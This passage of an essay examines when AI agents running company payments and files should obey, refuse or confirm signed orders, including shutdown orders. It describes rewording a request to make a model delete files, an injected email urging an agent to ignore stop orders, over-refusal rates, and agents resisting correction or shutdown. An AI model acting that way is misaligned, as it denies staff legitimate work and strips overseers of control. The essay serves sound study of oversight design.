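It also requires the model to recognise such orders. Sometimes that is easy, as when an agent that handles invoices receives an order to wipe every computer in the company, but an $800 payment to the wrong supplier looks like any other payment. In Leong's experiments, rewording a request made GPT-5.5 delete files it had previously left alone, which suggests that an attacker who is refused can try again in different words.

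Finally, refusing has to limit the harm. It does so when the order would start something irreversible and waiting would do little harm, but refusing an order to stop something that is already causing damage lets the damage continue.

But a model that judges the instructions it receives will make mistakes, and even a low error rate can be disruptive. Suppose the company's agents receive 10,000 instructions a day, one of them harmful. If the model refuses 90% of harmful instructions and 1% of legitimate ones, it will refuse about 100 legitimate instructions a day and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. Fewer than one refusal in 100 would be correct, and staff would soon learn to override them all.

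The result is different for rare and dangerous orders. Suppose the company receives ten orders a year to delete all its backups, and one is malicious. With the same error rates, the model would refuse an average of 0.9 malicious orders and 0.09 legitimate ones a year, so about 91% of its refusals would be correct. Although mistaken refusals are a good reason not to let the model question every order, they are therefore a weak objection to giving it a short list of orders to refuse.

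An attacker can also trick an agent into refusing legitimate orders. An email might say that thieves have stolen the manager's key and that the agent must ignore any order to stop. If the agent believes this, the attacker has in effect revoked the key without forging a revocation. A program that accepts only signed revocations would ignore the email, but that protection doesn't help if the agent can reject the manager's orders on its own judgment.

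The most serious objection is that a model that obeys only the orders it agrees with is harder to correct. If training has given it a mistaken idea of what is harmful, its developers need to stop it and retrain it, but it would judge their orders by the same mistaken idea. Developers could add an exception for correction, though a model free to decide when the exception applied could still conclude that it didn't.

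OpenAI also gives a political reason for wanting models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people. This objection applies less to root rules, which are few and public, though OpenAI still chooses them.

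### Two signed orders

Suppose the payment agent receives two orders signed with the finance manager's key, one to shut down and one to disable every other administrator's access. The agent cannot tell whether the manager sent them.

| Order | Harm if the agent obeys a false order | Harm if the agent refuses a genuine order |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Payments stop until someone restarts the agent | A faulty or hijacked agent keeps making payments |
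| Disable everyone else's access | Only the attacker can control the agent | An intruder using another administrator's account keeps access for longer |

The agent should obey the first order. If the order is false, the administrators can discover the mistake and restart the agent. If it's genuine and the agent refuses, they may have no other way to stop it. The agent's belief that it is working properly is weak evidence, because a faulty agent might believe the same.

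It should reject the second, because obeying would remove the people who could reverse the mistake. A security team may have good reasons to cut off accounts after a break-in, but it can suspend the suspicious ones and leave two trusted administrators in place. The company could add a rule to F that every order must leave at least two people besides the signer able to stop the agent. An ordinary program can count administrators, so the model does not have to judge anyone's motives. The rule would fail if the attacker had already created two false administrators, so adding an administrator should require several signatures.

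An order to shut down an agent can be unsafe. If a second agent watches for suspicious payments, a thief might shut it down before sending the money. This removes a check, much as disabling the administrators would. Letting the watching agent refuse to stop would still be unwise, since it may be the faulty one. The payment system can instead hold all payments whenever the watching agent is off.

A false shutdown can do serious harm in a hospital or a refrigerated warehouse. The second signature and safe state described earlier protect against this better than letting the agent decide in an emergency that it is too important to stop.

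In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude may object to a shutdown, but must not use deception or sabotage to resist it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic writes the rules and trains its models on them.

### Pausing to ask

An agent can hold an order, rather than obey or refuse it immediately, and ask a person to confirm it through a second channel. If an order to delete all the backups is signed with the manager's key, the agent could phone the manager on a number from the company's own records.

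OpenAI tells its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to treat an instruction as inapplicable if they suspect it is mistaken. When two root-level principles conflict, the default is inaction, which is sensible for a request to delete files. But if an agent is sending payments and is told to stop, "inaction" should mean stopping the payments, not ignoring the order.

Calling the manager would expose a stolen key, because the manager would deny having signed the order. The call would help less if the manager had signed after reading a false account number, because the manager might repeat the mistake on the phone. It would be useless against a dishonest manager, who would confirm the order. The agent should ask someone else, and tell that person what the order would do instead of asking only whether it is genuine.

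Coercion is harder to deal with. A manager who signs under threat may also confirm under threat, but a second person in another office could refuse. If a court lawfully orders the company to sign, however, that second person will probably confirm too, as Apple's lawyers would have done if Apple had lost its case. Confirmation can show that the company authorized an instruction, but not that the instruction is right.

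Questions also use up people's attention. If the agents called staff to query 1% of their 10,000 daily instructions, and each call took two minutes, staff would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day answering. People who confirm 100 instructions a day will start to confirm them without thinking. At 0.1%, the calls would take 20 minutes a day, and staff would be more likely to listen to each one.

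The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. An order to delete the backups should expire after a day. An order to stop should take effect before anyone confirms it, like the emergency stop described earlier. Otherwise, an attacker could prevent the agents from stopping by keeping the phone line busy.

Whom the agent asks matters most when the signer is in charge. If the head of the company orders the agents to destroy evidence of a fraud, calling the head's assistant adds almost no protection. The second person has to be someone the signer cannot dismiss or overrule, such as an outside director or a regulator, and the signer must not be able to change the number the agent calls.
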